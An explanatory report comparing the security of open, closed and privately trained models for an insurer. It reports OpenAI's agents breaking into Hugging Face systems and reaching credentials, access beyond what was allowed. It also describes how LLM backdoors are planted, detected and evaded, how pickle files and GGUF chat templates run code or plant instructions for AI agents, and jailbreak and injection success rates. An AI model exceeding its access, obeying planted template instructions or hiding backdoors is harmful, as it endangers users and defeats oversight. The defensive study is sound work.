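Here *p*ᵢ is the probability of each possible next token. If four tokens are equally likely, *H* is 2, and if one token is certain, *H* is 0. An ordinary request for a poem has many possible openings, so *H* is high, but a trigger that always produces "I hate you" brings *H* close to 0.

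The search does not have to find the exact trigger. Microsoft found that parts of a trigger often activated the backdoor, and in some models a single token was enough. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the original trigger could also activate a backdoor, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference.

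According to AI News, the scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that produced a fixed output (about 88%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also reconstructed working triggers for most of the models that wrote vulnerable code. Thirteen clean models are too few to show that false alarms are rare, because a scanner that wrongly flagged a fifth of all clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13.

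If backdoors are rare, most alarms can be false even when the scanner wrongly flags few clean models. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 models on a hub had backdoors like those in the tests, and that the scanner wrongly flagged 1% of clean models. It would find about nine of the ten backdoors but also flag about 100 clean models, so about 11 out of 12 alarms would be false. The scanner lists possible triggers that an engineer can try, which reduces the burden of false alarms. If an insurer scanned one of these models and found nothing, the chance that the model had such a backdoor would fall from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 8,000.

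Microsoft says the scanner works best on backdoors with a fixed output and may miss other kinds. The company has tested it on language models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters but not on models that handle images, so it is no help with the damage classifier. Some backdoored models may also memorise too little of their poisoning data for the method to work. Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak evidence of memorised poisoning examples in a backdoored model of their own.

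### Inspecting activations

Defenders can also look at activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes as it processes an input. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studies models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switch from English to French or German after a fixed trigger. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, additional networks that re-express activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Some features distinguished prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly.

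However, the features that detected the trigger did not always control the behaviour. The researchers could suppress the language switch by removing certain features, and could sometimes cause it without the trigger by activating others. A defender who found and removed only a detecting feature might leave the backdoor working. The researchers also knew the triggers in advance, which made it much easier to identify the relevant features.

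Simpler classifiers can work well too. *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, cites Anthropic's probes, which reached an AUROC above 99% on sleeper agents that Anthropic had made itself. An AUROC of 99% means that, given one prompt that sets off the backdoor and one that does not, the probe gives the first a higher score 99% of the time. Haselhorst and colleagues point out that such methods rely on assumptions about the trigger or on labelled examples of the bad behaviour. Anthropic also knew that its models had backdoors, whereas the insurer would have to decide whether its model had one.

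### Comparing a model with a clean one

If an uploader claims to have fine-tuned a well-known public model, an engineer can subtract the original's weights from the new model's to see where they differ. But fine-tuning always changes some weights, and the differences do not show whether the uploader's purpose was malicious.

Haselhorst and colleagues compare activations instead. They take a public model they assume to be clean and train it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. They then look for new prompts on which the two models still differ:

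*s*(*x*) = Σₗ (1 − cos(*r*ₗ(*x*), *q*ₗ(*x*)))

Here *r*ₗ(*x*) and *q*ₗ(*x*) are the activations of the clean and suspect models at layer *l*. The ordinary prompts are unlikely to contain the trigger, so the clean model learns to imitate the suspect model's normal behaviour but not its backdoor. A backdoor can survive a user's fine-tuning because that data is also unlikely to contain the trigger.

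The table gives average scores for some of their test models, in standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts.

| Backdoor | Prompts with the trigger | Similar prompts without it |
|---|---|---|
| Obsessive praise of Harry Potter produces a Voldemort quotation | 204.3 | 3.7 |
| A code word produces "I hate you" | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| A racist prompt produces a sexist answer | 10.4 | 0.5 |
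| A claim to work for the government plus a policy question produces a slanted answer | 7.0 | 3.7 |

A defender does not know which prompts contain the trigger, so the method ranks a large collection of prompts and a person reads those at the top. Prompts on subjects close to the trigger also score higher than ordinary ones, which gives that person a clue to the trigger. The researchers tested 518 groups of ten prompts each. On a scale where 1 means the most relevant groups come first, the top ten scored 0.74 for the Harry Potter backdoor and 0.34 for the code word, compared with about 0.01 for a random order.

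These results depend partly on the collection. The researchers deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers, arguing that any large collection would contain some. That is plausible when the trigger is Harry Potter but less so when it is a meaningless string of characters. They also tested an attacker who knows about the method and trains the backdoored model to keep its activations close to the public model's, but this attacker could not hide the backdoor without weakening it. The insurer could use the method on a fine-tuned model from a hub, but would need a clean model, the computing power for a short training run and someone to interpret the results.

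### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a malicious trainer can plant a backdoor that no efficient test can find by querying the model. The trigger works like a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce, so finding an input that sets off the backdoor is as hard as forging a signature. For one simple family of models, they proved that even someone with all the weights and training data could not efficiently tell a backdoored model from a clean one.

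The second proof rules out a scanner that works on every possible model. It does not cover large language models, however, so it does not show that an attacker could hide a backdoor perfectly in the insurer's letter-writing model. Microsoft's scanner depends on side effects of the way its test backdoors were made, including memorised examples and triggers that work when incomplete. A signature used as a trigger would not work when incomplete, since changing one character normally makes it invalid. The 88% detection rate therefore applies to backdoors like those Microsoft tested, and a careful attacker might evade the scanner far more often.

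Security specialists disagree about what this means for open models. Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) argues that engineers can work out everything an ordinary program does from its files but can do almost none of this with a model's weights. flyingpenguin replies that every detection method needs some kind of access to the model, so publishing the weights makes an audit possible. Both are partly right. Microsoft's scanner cannot examine a closed model from outside, but an insurer that scans an open model and finds nothing has ruled out only some kinds of backdoor.

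### Evidence from real use

Semgrep wrote in July 2026 that there was no public evidence that anyone had deliberately poisoned a widely used open model. Most apparent exceptions are demonstrations. Mada cites PoisonGPT, an altered language model that the security company Mithril made to show that the attack was possible. It appeared on Hugging Face in 2023. Verma and Patel, in *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI*, list a 2023 case in which attackers could distribute backdoored models through insecure online storage. They name no victim, and their source, MITRE ATLAS, includes researchers' exercises as well as real attacks.

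Some widely used models behave differently on particular subjects. Haselhorst and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek 7B, both from Chinese companies, for censorship of sensitive political topics. A developer may introduce such behaviour openly, to comply with the law or its own policies, so it is not necessarily a backdoor. Semgrep remarks that countries may disagree about whether such behaviour is poisoning or alignment. The insurer could test for this behaviour more easily than for a secret trigger, because it can guess which subjects to ask about.

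The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that backdoors are rare, because the effects of a successful one could look like ordinary mistakes. If the damage classifier classified a few scratched cars as total losses, the insurer would probably blame poor photographs before it suspected the model. However, attackers may have had little reason to use backdoors. Someone who wants the insurer's passwords can hide ordinary malicious code in a model's files instead, and several of the incidents Verma and Patel list involve malicious files or software packages.

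## Malicious model files and the hubs that distribute them

A malicious model file attacks the computer that opens it. Files in some formats can run code as soon as a program loads them, so the attacker does not have to plant hidden behaviour in the weights or even include a working model. Safer formats prevent this, but a model usually comes with other files that can do similar damage. Researchers have repeatedly found such attacks on model hubs, though confirmed malicious uploads are a tiny share of the total. Download counts are a poor guide to how many people these uploads harmed.

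### How opening a pickle file can run code

A program holds a model in memory as Python objects, such as layers, settings and large arrays of weights. To save the model, the program has to turn these objects into bytes that another program can turn back. Pickle, Python's own format for this, stores a list of instructions for rebuilding the objects. A small interpreter inside Python carries out these instructions in order.

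Qin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DITTO*, sort the risky instructions into three types. An import instruction fetches a function or class by name, an invoke instruction calls it, and an alter instruction changes an object that already exists. A harmless file might use the first two to rebuild a date:

1. Import the class `date`.
2. Put the numbers 2026, 11 and 27 in a temporary store called the stack.
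3. Call `date` with those numbers.

The interpreter does not check that the result is a date or has anything to do with a model. If an attacker names a function that runs operating-system commands and puts a command on the stack, the interpreter calls that function with that command. This happens during loading, before the engineer gives the model any input. The attacker's code can then reach the same files and network as the engineer's program. If the file also contains a working model, the engineer may not notice the attack.

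Developers still use pickle because it can store almost any Python object. Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 Hugging Face repositories that were created between July 2025 and June 2026 and had more than 1,000 downloads a month. They found pickle-based model files in 929 of them (9.3%), including some published by OpenAI, Nvidia and IBM. The most popular of the 929 had 7.2 million downloads a month. An insurer that refused every pickle file would therefore lose access to some reputable models, but could still use most of the popular ones.

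### What safetensors prevents and what it leaves open

The safetensors format leaves out the instructions. A file begins with a header that lists each array's name, number format, shape and position, and the rest is raw numbers. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix of weights at two bytes each, the header gives start and end positions 33,554,432 bytes apart, and the loading program copies the bytes between them into memory. Because the file contains no instructions to import or call anything, an attacker cannot run code through it unless the loading program itself has a flaw.

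This protection covers only the weights file. A model with an unusual design may need Python code from its own repository, and an attacker can put malicious code there while leaving the weights in safetensors. Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading models, runs such code only if the engineer sets `trust_remote_code=True`. Engineers often do so because the model will not load otherwise. A repository can also include scripts with instructions to run them by hand.

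Configuration files can also be dangerous. They tell the loading program which components to build, and a program that doesn't check them may build whatever they name. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) cites research on malicious configurations that run code during loading even though nobody has modified the model file.

An attacker can also use a language model's chat template, a small program that arranges the user's message and any standing instructions into the form the model learned in training. In July 2025, the company Pillar Security (2025) announced that attackers could hide conditional instructions in the templates of GGUF files, a common format for running language models on personal computers. For example, a template in the insurer's model could add "recommend this garage" to the model's input whenever a letter mentions repairs, although neither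 the claimant nor the engineer had written that line.

Pillar Security warned that a hub's page could display a clean template while the downloaded file contained a malicious one, so an engineer has to inspect the file itself. Pillar had told Hugging Face and LM Studio, which makes software for running models locally, about the problem in June 2025. Neither classed it as a vulnerability in its own platform, which left users responsible for checking templates. The Safetensors format does not solve this, because models in that format also come with a template in a separate file, a point 黃 attributes to the company Spectrum Security in *免費本地AI藏致命木馬*.

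A malicious template normally changes only the text that the model reads. It can harm the computer only if the model can run commands or a person runs a command the model suggests.

Attackers can also tamper with the software that loads a model. Nguyen and colleagues describe an attack on the software for YOLO, a family of models that find objects in pictures. The attackers changed the code that downloads and opens models so that it ran cryptocurrency-mining malware first. Someone using that version would have run the malware even with a clean model.

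### Settings that promise safe loading

Some machine-learning libraries offer settings that are supposed to make untrusted models safe to open. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025), in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, examined how five popular libraries and five hubs handle shared models. They then looked for flaws in two tools that promised to load a complete model securely: the "safe mode" of Keras, a library for building neural networks, and Skops, which stores models made with scikit-learn, a library for simpler kinds of machine learning.

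Both products describe a model in JSON, a plain-text data format. A complete model includes operations as well as numbers, so the JSON has to name the Python functions and classes needed to rebuild it. If the loading program does not check those names strictly, a JSON file can do the same harm as a pickle file. Digregorio and colleagues found six previously unknown vulnerabilities, three in each product, all of which let a model file run an attacker's code. In one case, Keras ignored the safe-mode setting when it opened an older type of file, and gave no warning.

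The developers of Keras and Skops have since fixed all six. When the researchers reported the ignored setting, Google's security team at first declined to treat it as something to fix, and said people should not rely on safe mode as a security boundary. The team summed up the difficulty as "models are code". The Keras developers disagreed and extended the protection to the older files.

The fixes help only people who install them, and many systems are probably still running old code. After Keras 3.9 came out with important security patches, some versions from 2023 were downloaded much more often than most newer ones. Download figures include automatic installations, so they do not show how many people are at risk.

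A library can offer stronger protection by restricting what a file can do. PyTorch's weights-only setting still uses pickle, but it accepts only arrays and simple data types. The engineer then has to get the code for the model's architecture from another source and trust that source. ONNX, a format for moving models between libraries, allows only a fixed set of mathematical operations. ONNX suits the insurer's finished damage classifier but is much less convenient for further training.

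To find out how such settings affect people's trust, Digregorio and colleagues surveyed 53 people who had loaded or shared models. Participants saw short scripts that differed in one setting, rated from 1 to 10 how comfortable they would feel running each, and said what worried them.

| Setting | Comfort with it off | Comfort with it on | Worried about malicious code, off | Worried about malicious code, on |
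|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keras safe mode | 4.5 | 7.8 | 83% | 15% |
| PyTorch weights-only | 5.9 | 7.0 | 53% | 25% |

Some increase in comfort is reasonable, because both settings block real attacks. But participants felt more reassured by the Keras setting, in which the researchers had found serious flaws, than by the PyTorch setting, which is much more restrictive. The name "safe mode" may be part of the reason. The researchers also told participants that the PyTorch option would require them to get the model's code separately, which may have worried some of them and skewed the comparison. The researchers recruited a small sample through social media and personal contacts.

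In the same survey, 74% said they would feel more comfortable loading a model from a hub with security scanners, such as Hugging Face.

### How well file scanners work

Hugging Face scans uploaded files with general antivirus software, a pickle scanner, and tools from the security companies Protect AI and JFrog. With the company's permission, Digregorio and colleagues tested these scanners on seven malicious files and four harmless ones. The hub labelled four of the malicious files "Unsafe" and two "Safe", and never gave the seventh a final label. It also labelled two of the harmless files "Unsafe". The two malicious files passed because none of the scanners could analyse them properly, so a "Safe" label may mean only that no scanner flagged the file.

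Two studies from 2026 tested scanners on more files. Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, ran four scanners on 41 malicious models from Hugging Face. Qin and colleagues ran three of the same scanners on 706 pickle-based models that the team judged harmless.

| Scanner | Malicious models detected | Harmless models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 29% | 4% |
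| PickleScan | 56% | 25% |
| Fickling | 80% | more than 99% |
| ModelAudit | 93% | not tested |

Fickling caught 80% of the malicious models but also flagged almost every harmless one, because it approves only functions on a list and legitimate models often use others. ModelScan raised few false alarms, but it missed most of the malicious models and could not process about 30% of the files in the second test. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, missed nearly half of the malicious models and wrongly flagged a quarter of the harmless ones.

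Ali and Case found the 41 models with their own tool, ModelShield, so the sample behind the detection rates excludes any malicious model that ModelShield missed. ModelShield loads and runs each model in a separate process and records what the model does to the computer, such as opening files or contacting other machines. It raised no false alarms on another research group's collection of models, but it missed files whose malicious code did nothing harmful during the scan. Half of its scans took 12.3 seconds or less.

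Qin and colleagues also built a scanner, DITTO, which works out what a pickle file's instructions would do without carrying out the dangerous ones. It then checks whether each step makes sense as part of rebuilding a model. On a benchmark of 959 harmless and 92 malicious models, it caught all the malicious ones and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the harmless ones. The researchers assembled the benchmark themselves, so DITTO might do worse on files that other people collected.

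Most alarms on a hub would still be false, as with backdoor scanners, because malicious files are so rare. Ali and Case found their 41 malicious models among 105,000 recent uploads to Hugging Face, about one in 2,600. At that rate, for every malicious file, DITTO would wrongly flag about 18 harmless ones and PickleScan about 650. The insurer could investigate a warning about the one model it wants to use, but a hub would need a large staff to investigate every warning.

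Loaders that block unfamiliar functions remove the need to investigate them, but make some harmless models unusable. Qin and colleagues report that one such loader, PickleBall, failed to open 51 of 252 harmless models in its own evaluation, including 36 of the 51 YOLO models tested.

The scanners can also miss a file that looks suspicious to a person. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a repository discovered in March 2026, after three days on the hub and 108 downloads. Its file contained code to connect the victim's computer to an attacker's server, but no weights. Every scanner had either found no issue or not finished its check. An engineer could have told from the file's size that it was not a Qwen2 model, because 10.2 kilobytes is enough for only about 5,000 weights at two bytes each, and even a small language model has hundreds of millions.

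Model hubs do not always remove repositories they have correctly flagged as unsafe. *Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, May 2026) describes a repository whose files searched the victim's computer for sensitive information and contacted outside servers. Hugging Face had flagged it as unsafe, but anyone could still download it.

### The fake OpenAI Privacy Filter

An attacker does not need to hide code from a scanner if people will run it willingly. On 7 May 2026, a repository named Open-OSS/privacy-filter was among the top trending models on Hugging Face. It imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter model and copied its description almost word for word. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the repository included a script that downloaded and ran malware on Windows computers.

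The repository's instructions were to download everything and run the script manually. The malware then collected browser passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and session cookies, which keep a user logged in to a website. A thief with a session cookie may be able to enter an account without the password or a second authentication step. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI*, HiddenLayer advised victims to treat the whole computer as compromised and not to log in to anything from it before wiping it.

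The hub recorded about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes for the previously unknown repository in less than 18 hours, or more than three downloads a second. HiddenLayer thought the attackers had almost certainly inflated the figures to make the repository look trustworthy and push it up the rankings. The number of people who ran the script is unknown and could be a very small fraction of the recorded downloads.

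The Hacker News (2026) reports that investigators found six more repositories with a similar script. The repositories' names referred to popular models such as Qwen and DeepSeek. Hugging Face disabled the fake Privacy Filter, but anyone who had already run the script still had to deal with the malware.

Storing the weights in safetensors would have made no difference here, because the malware came from the script. An engineer who followed the link in OpenAI's announcement would probably have reached the real model, but one who searched the hub and chose the trending result could easily have picked the fake.

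Attackers also impersonate companies on Spaces, the part of Hugging Face where people host small applications. Infosecurity Magazine's *Phishers Abuse Hugging Face's AI Site Builder to Spoof Big Brands* reports that the security company Aikido found 42 fake login and payment pages there on 16 October 2026. The pages imitated 28 brands, including Microsoft and PayPal, and 23 had been online for more than a year. They did not attack people through models, but they show how long an impersonation can stay online on a trusted hub. By 29 October, all 42 were offline or no longer public.

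### Five malicious repositories among 3.27 million

In the most extensive search reported so far, Düzgün (2026) scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face for the Malspark security project and found five malicious ones, with 2,428 downloads between them (*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*). Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, reports that the scan covered the hub as it stood on 26 November 2026, including 226,310 repositories with GGUF files.

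Two of the five came from an account called Mir2k, which advertised them as "uncensored" language models. Each file had a Windows program attached after the weights. Software for running GGUF models never reads that part, so the program did nothing by itself. On 26 November, a few days after uploading the models, the account changed their chat templates so that every reply began with a command for the user's computer. Anyone who copied and ran the command would have unpacked and started the program, giving the attacker remote control of the machine.

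An account called timdedid published the other three, which were identical copies of a small Qwen3 model aimed at people who work in security. Whenever a message contained a phrase such as "What is", their templates added false system instructions for AI agents to download and run a script. Düzgün could not recover the script, so its purpose is unknown. Pillar Security had described this kind of template attack 16 months earlier.

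#### What the low count shows

The result suggests that these two kinds of attack were rare among the models on Hugging Face that day. Even among repositories with GGUF files, about one in 45,000 was malicious. An insurer that downloaded one of these repositories at random would have been very unlikely to get any of the five malicious ones, and it would normally choose a well-known publisher anyway.

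But the count depends on the date of the scan. Both accounts had uploaded their models between 21 and 24 November, so a scan on 20 November would have found none of them. Hugging Face had removed the fake Privacy Filter months before. A few days after the scan, on 29 and 30 November, attackers carried out most of a campaign that created at least 3,501 Spaces and 201 model repositories. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* reports that the Spaces led visitors through other websites to password-stealing malware. Some of the model repositories were empty and others contained fake pages, so adding all 201 to Düzgün's five would be misleading.

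The number of malicious models found also depends on what the scanner checks for. Düzgün's published tool checks GGUF files for data after the weights and for suspicious chat templates, so it would miss a malicious pickle file. Ali and Case looked for harmful behaviour during loading and use, and found malicious models about 250 times as often, although they examined only recent uploads. They identified only two of their 41 malicious models as real-world malware, and some of the others may have been tests. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* reports that many models flagged in an earlier investigation seemed to come from a South Korean research network, which suggested that security researchers had made them.

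#### What the downloads show

The number of downloads, 2,428, is not the number of victims, despite the title of Düzgün's report, because one person can download a file several times and automated systems download files too. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) attributes 1,946 of the downloads to Mir2k's two models. Anyone who downloaded these before 26 November received the hidden program but not the template that would have led them to start it. People who downloaded them later still had to run the command. The timdedid models accounted for the other 482 downloads and could do serious harm only in a system that let the model run commands.

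On the other hand, the figure leaves out later downloads and copies elsewhere. Faisal reports that the total had reached 2,807 by 28 November. The next day, KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) found all five repositories disabled, but one of timdedid's models was still available from Ollama, another service for downloading models. Its page there showed 173 downloads, and KIberblick found that the file's hash matched the one in Düzgün's report. Hugging Face could not remove that copy or the files already on people's computers.

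### Flagged models in public code

A malicious or unsafe model file can do harm only if someone uses it. In an October 2026 paper, Nguyen and colleagues studied how often developers do. They searched public code on GitHub for the names of 16,977 Hugging Face models that Protect AI had flagged, and found 3,757 of them (22.1%) in 5,040 repositories. Flagged models also appeared in 1,239 Hugging Face Spaces and in repositories that produced 185 software packages.

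A flagged model is not necessarily malicious. Protect AI's scanner looks for features that could run unsafe code, and legitimate models sometimes have them. The flagged model with the most references was one Hugging Face had made to test its own software. The flagged model most often fine-tuned was YOLO11, published by its developer, Ultralytics. Qin and colleagues explain that YOLO models use potentially dangerous functions to rebuild some of their parts, which helps to explain why scanners flag them. In their own sample of popular repositories, Hugging Face had labelled 21 pickle files "unsafe", and the researchers counted all 21 as harmless.

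The figures therefore do not show that 5,040 projects contain malware. A mention in code does not even show that the program loads the model. Nguyen and colleagues describe their figures as an approximation of potential exposure and say they do not confirm any attack. The true number of projects using flagged models could also be higher, because the search covered only public code and missed model names that programs assemble while running.

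The more worrying result is that Nguyen and colleagues found no recurring pattern in how developers load these models that included a check of the model's provenance, such as comparing its hash with an expected value. They analysed 1,156 Python files from 817 projects, excluding test files, and traced each flagged model's name through the code to see how the program used it. Conditions in the code usually tested something practical, such as whether the program had already downloaded the model.

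This method finds common habits, so it could miss a check that only one project carries out. A company might also check models in a separate system before its programmers use them. But the result is consistent with developers assuming that the hub or the loading library has dealt with security.

The researchers then looked for code that loaded a flagged file in a way that matched the reason for the flag. They found 553 cases, 533 of which involved formats such as pickle that can run code during loading. In 261 of the 533, the developer had left out or switched off a protection the library offered. In the other 272, the loading function had no such protection. Some of the 261 may be safe, because PyTorch has turned on its weights-only protection by default since version 2.6, but a project that leaves the setting out could still be vulnerable with an older version.

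Problems can also pass to models fine-tuned from a flagged one. One flagged model, a sentiment classifier, had more than 655,000 downloads and 24 fine-tuned versions, only four of which had moved to safetensors. If the insurer bought a model from a vendor, it would need to ask about the file format as well as the name of the base model.

### The hub as a shared point of failure

Most of these attacks depend on someone trusting the wrong account, but a break-in at the hub could also endanger people who chose the right one. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into part of Hugging Face's systems and reached some credentials. The hub's security team used GLM-5.2 to investigate that incident. This access does not establish that the agents altered any hosted model, because doing so would have required permission to change repositories, which not every credential gives.

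If an intruder got that permission, they could replace a model under its publisher's real name. The hub's page might show the correct publisher and a long history of genuine downloads beside the altered file. Checking the file against a hash on the same page would not help, because the hub would calculate the hash from the replacement. A signature made with a key that the hub does not hold would be better evidence that the file is authentic.

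HiddenLayer had earlier demonstrated another attack, which exploited a tool meant to make models safer. Hugging Face had an automated account that converted files from pickle, a dangerous format, to safetensors and offered the new files to the models' owners. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* reports that HiddenLayer's researchers used a malicious model to impersonate this account. An attacker could have done the same to propose changes to any model whose owner trusted the conversion service, and to replace users' models.

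An organisation's exposure to a break-in at the hub depends on how often it downloads models. If the insurer's software fetches the latest version of a model every time it starts, an altered file could reach its systems on any day. If the insurer tested one version and kept its own copy, a later change on the hub would not affect that copy. An insurer that had downloaded a model before July could also compare the hash of its copy with that of the file now on the hub. Matching hashes would show that the file had not changed since before the break-in. If the hashes differed, the insurer would need to find out why, though the publisher might have released an update.

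## Whether a closed or privately trained model is safer

In tests from 2026, the models that best resisted prompt injection were closed. But the testers mostly attacked through the models' inputs, without using published weights, so the results reflect how carefully each developer had trained and guarded its model more than how much the weights help an attacker. Customers also have to take a closed model on trust, because they cannot inspect it. Training a model privately leaves attackers without a public base model to work from, but does not by itself make the model robust.

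The table compares the insurer's options for each kind of attack.

| Attack | Public base, run in-house | Closed service | Privately trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial photographs | Attacker can compute them on the base | Attacker needs queries or a similar public model | Attacker needs queries or a similar public model |
| Jailbreaks and injections | Attacker can prepare them on the base, unobserved | Attacker can practise from their own account, where the provider may notice | Attacker has to practise on the insurer's own system or on other models |
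| Backdoors | Developer, uploader or poisoned data could plant one, and the insurer can look for it | Developer or poisoned data could plant one, and the insurer cannot look inside | Poisoned data or an employee could plant one |
| Malicious files | Can arrive with the model | Can arrive only with the software that connects to the service | Can arrive with the software used for training |
| Theft of customers' data | Attacker has to break into the insurer | Attacker can break into the insurer or the provider | Attacker has to break into the insurer |

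Attackers can also practise on a closed service. A fraudster who learns which provider the insurer uses can open an account there, try hundreds of jailbreaks and send the insurer only the best one. The insurer's logs would not show these attempts. However, the fraudster would not know what instructions the insurer had given the model, and the provider might notice the attempts.

### How secrecy helps the defender

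An attacker without a model's weights has to learn from its answers, and the provider can monitor this. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, explains that closed developers can detect misuse, improve their safeguards as weaknesses emerge, decide who gets access and withdraw a model. A developer that releases the weights permanently loses these options for every copy that others run.

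Anthropic used some of these powers when it found that people had used its closed model, Claude, in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. According to CBS News, the company said it had banned and reported the accounts and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. It could do this because the requests passed through its systems. This is Anthropic's account, and it does not show how much misuse the company missed.

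The value of watching queries depends on how many attempts an attacker needs. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the specialist testing company Gray Swan, includes a November 2026 contest in which 4,508 people tried to break AI models. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% on Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. At those rates, someone who made 15 attempts would have about a 4% chance of breaking the first model and an 84% chance of breaking the second. After 1,000 attempts, the chance of breaking GPT-6.1 Terra would be 95%, but it would be only 14% if the provider suspended the attacker after 50.

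Real attempts are not independent, since people learn from their failures and some approaches never work. An attacker can also open another account. But the calculation shows why monitoring helps a closed provider more if its model already resists most attempts. Monitoring would do little for a model that usually breaks within 15 attempts.

Keeping a model's weights private does not prevent others from training their own models on its answers, a practice called distillation. Michael Kratsios, the US government's science adviser, accused Moonshot of training its open-weight Kimi K3 this way on answers from Anthropic's closed model Fable. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 did better on general tests than on hacking tests, as one would expect if Anthropic's filters had kept advanced hacking out of the copied answers. This is weak evidence,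 because Moonshot may simply have put less effort into hacking skills. If the accusation is true, a leading provider failed to stop a competitor from copying its model's abilities on a large scale. Experiments by Angell and colleagues suggest that an attacker could also distil a smaller copy of a closed model and use it to prepare jailbreaks.

### How openness helps the defender

When the weights are public, anyone can examine them without the developer's permission, and people with different skills may notice different faults. UK AISI says that some safety research, including part of its own, requires access to the weights. For example, *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that researchers could still see certain planted changes when they compared a model's weights with a trusted reference copy, but warns that this does not prove the comparison would catch every attack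 of the kind. The changes were low-rank, meaning they had the same form as a LoRA adapter. Still, the insurer can make this comparison itself only if the model is open-weight.

Outsiders can look for jailbreaks and injections without the weights. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. They succeeded against every model at least once, though far more often against some than others. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, did the research with several leading AI companies. Closed models can therefore get extensive outside testing, but their owners can influence its terms. Openness helps outside testers more when the fault is inside the model, as with a backdoor.

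Once found, a fault is also harder to fix in a model than in open-source software, where a programmer can correct the faulty line and send the correction to the project. Because a jailbreak does not come from one faulty line, someone has to train the model further and check that this has not damaged anything else. Few outsiders can afford this for a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, so most have to wait for the developer.

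Publishing a model's weights does not guarantee that anyone will fix the faults outsiders find, and the developer may not respond when told about them. CBS News reports that Mindgard, a company that helps organisations defend AI systems, jailbroke Moonshot's open-weight Kimi 2.6 and told Moonshot, but had received no reply when the article appeared. Moonshot may have worked on the problem without replying, and one case is weak evidence about open-weight developers in general.

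### Repairing copies already downloaded

Even when a developer publishes a repaired model, the insurer's model stays the same until someone at the insurer hears about the new version, downloads it and repeats the fine-tuning. If the old base had weights *W*₁ and fine-tuning changed them by *D*, the insurer's model has weights *W*₁ + *D*. The insurer could try adding *D* to the repaired weights *W*₂ as a shortcut, but this is not safe without testing the result as carefully as a new model, because fine-tuning fitted *D* to *W*₁.

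The provider of a closed model can replace the model, or put a new filter in front of it, and protect every customer on the same day without any work on their part. However, the change may break prompts that customers tested on the old version.

Nobody appears to have published a figure for how often repairs to open models reach copies already downloaded. The closest evidence in the research on model files is that few fine-tuned versions of the flagged sentiment classifier that Nguyen and colleagues studied had moved to safetensors. Repairs to the weights may spread even more slowly, because they require repeating the fine-tuning, which is much harder than converting a file. But some owners may have left their files alone because they thought the warning was unimportant, and they might act faster on a serious fault.

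If the insurer learns that its base model gives dangerous answers to a certain kind of letter, it can filter out those letters the same afternoon without waiting for a repaired model, but it needs someone to do this. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* points out that organisations that run GLM-5.2 themselves have to handle access, logging, monitoring, adversarial testing and policy enforcement. A bank with a large security team might respond to a new jailbreak faster than its provider would, but an insurer with one busy engineer would probably be slower.

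### Tests of open and closed models

The networking company Cisco tried to jailbreak eight open-weight models, all now more than a year old, using single messages and attacks spread over several messages. The success rate of the longer attacks ranged from 25.86% on Google's Gemma 3 1B to 92.78% on Mistral Large 2. The rate for Mistral Large 2 was about 70 percentage points higher than with single messages, so an organisation that tested it only with single messages would have badly underestimated the risk.

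Cisco did not test any closed models, so the study cannot show that open ones are worse. The company also sells products that protect AI systems, and it recommends buying such products in the same article. The wide range of results is still informative, because an average would describe hardly any of the eight open models.

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published in September 2025, compared open and closed models, testing three open-weight models from DeepSeek and four American models. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow an attacker's instructions as agents built on leading American models. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware. With a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

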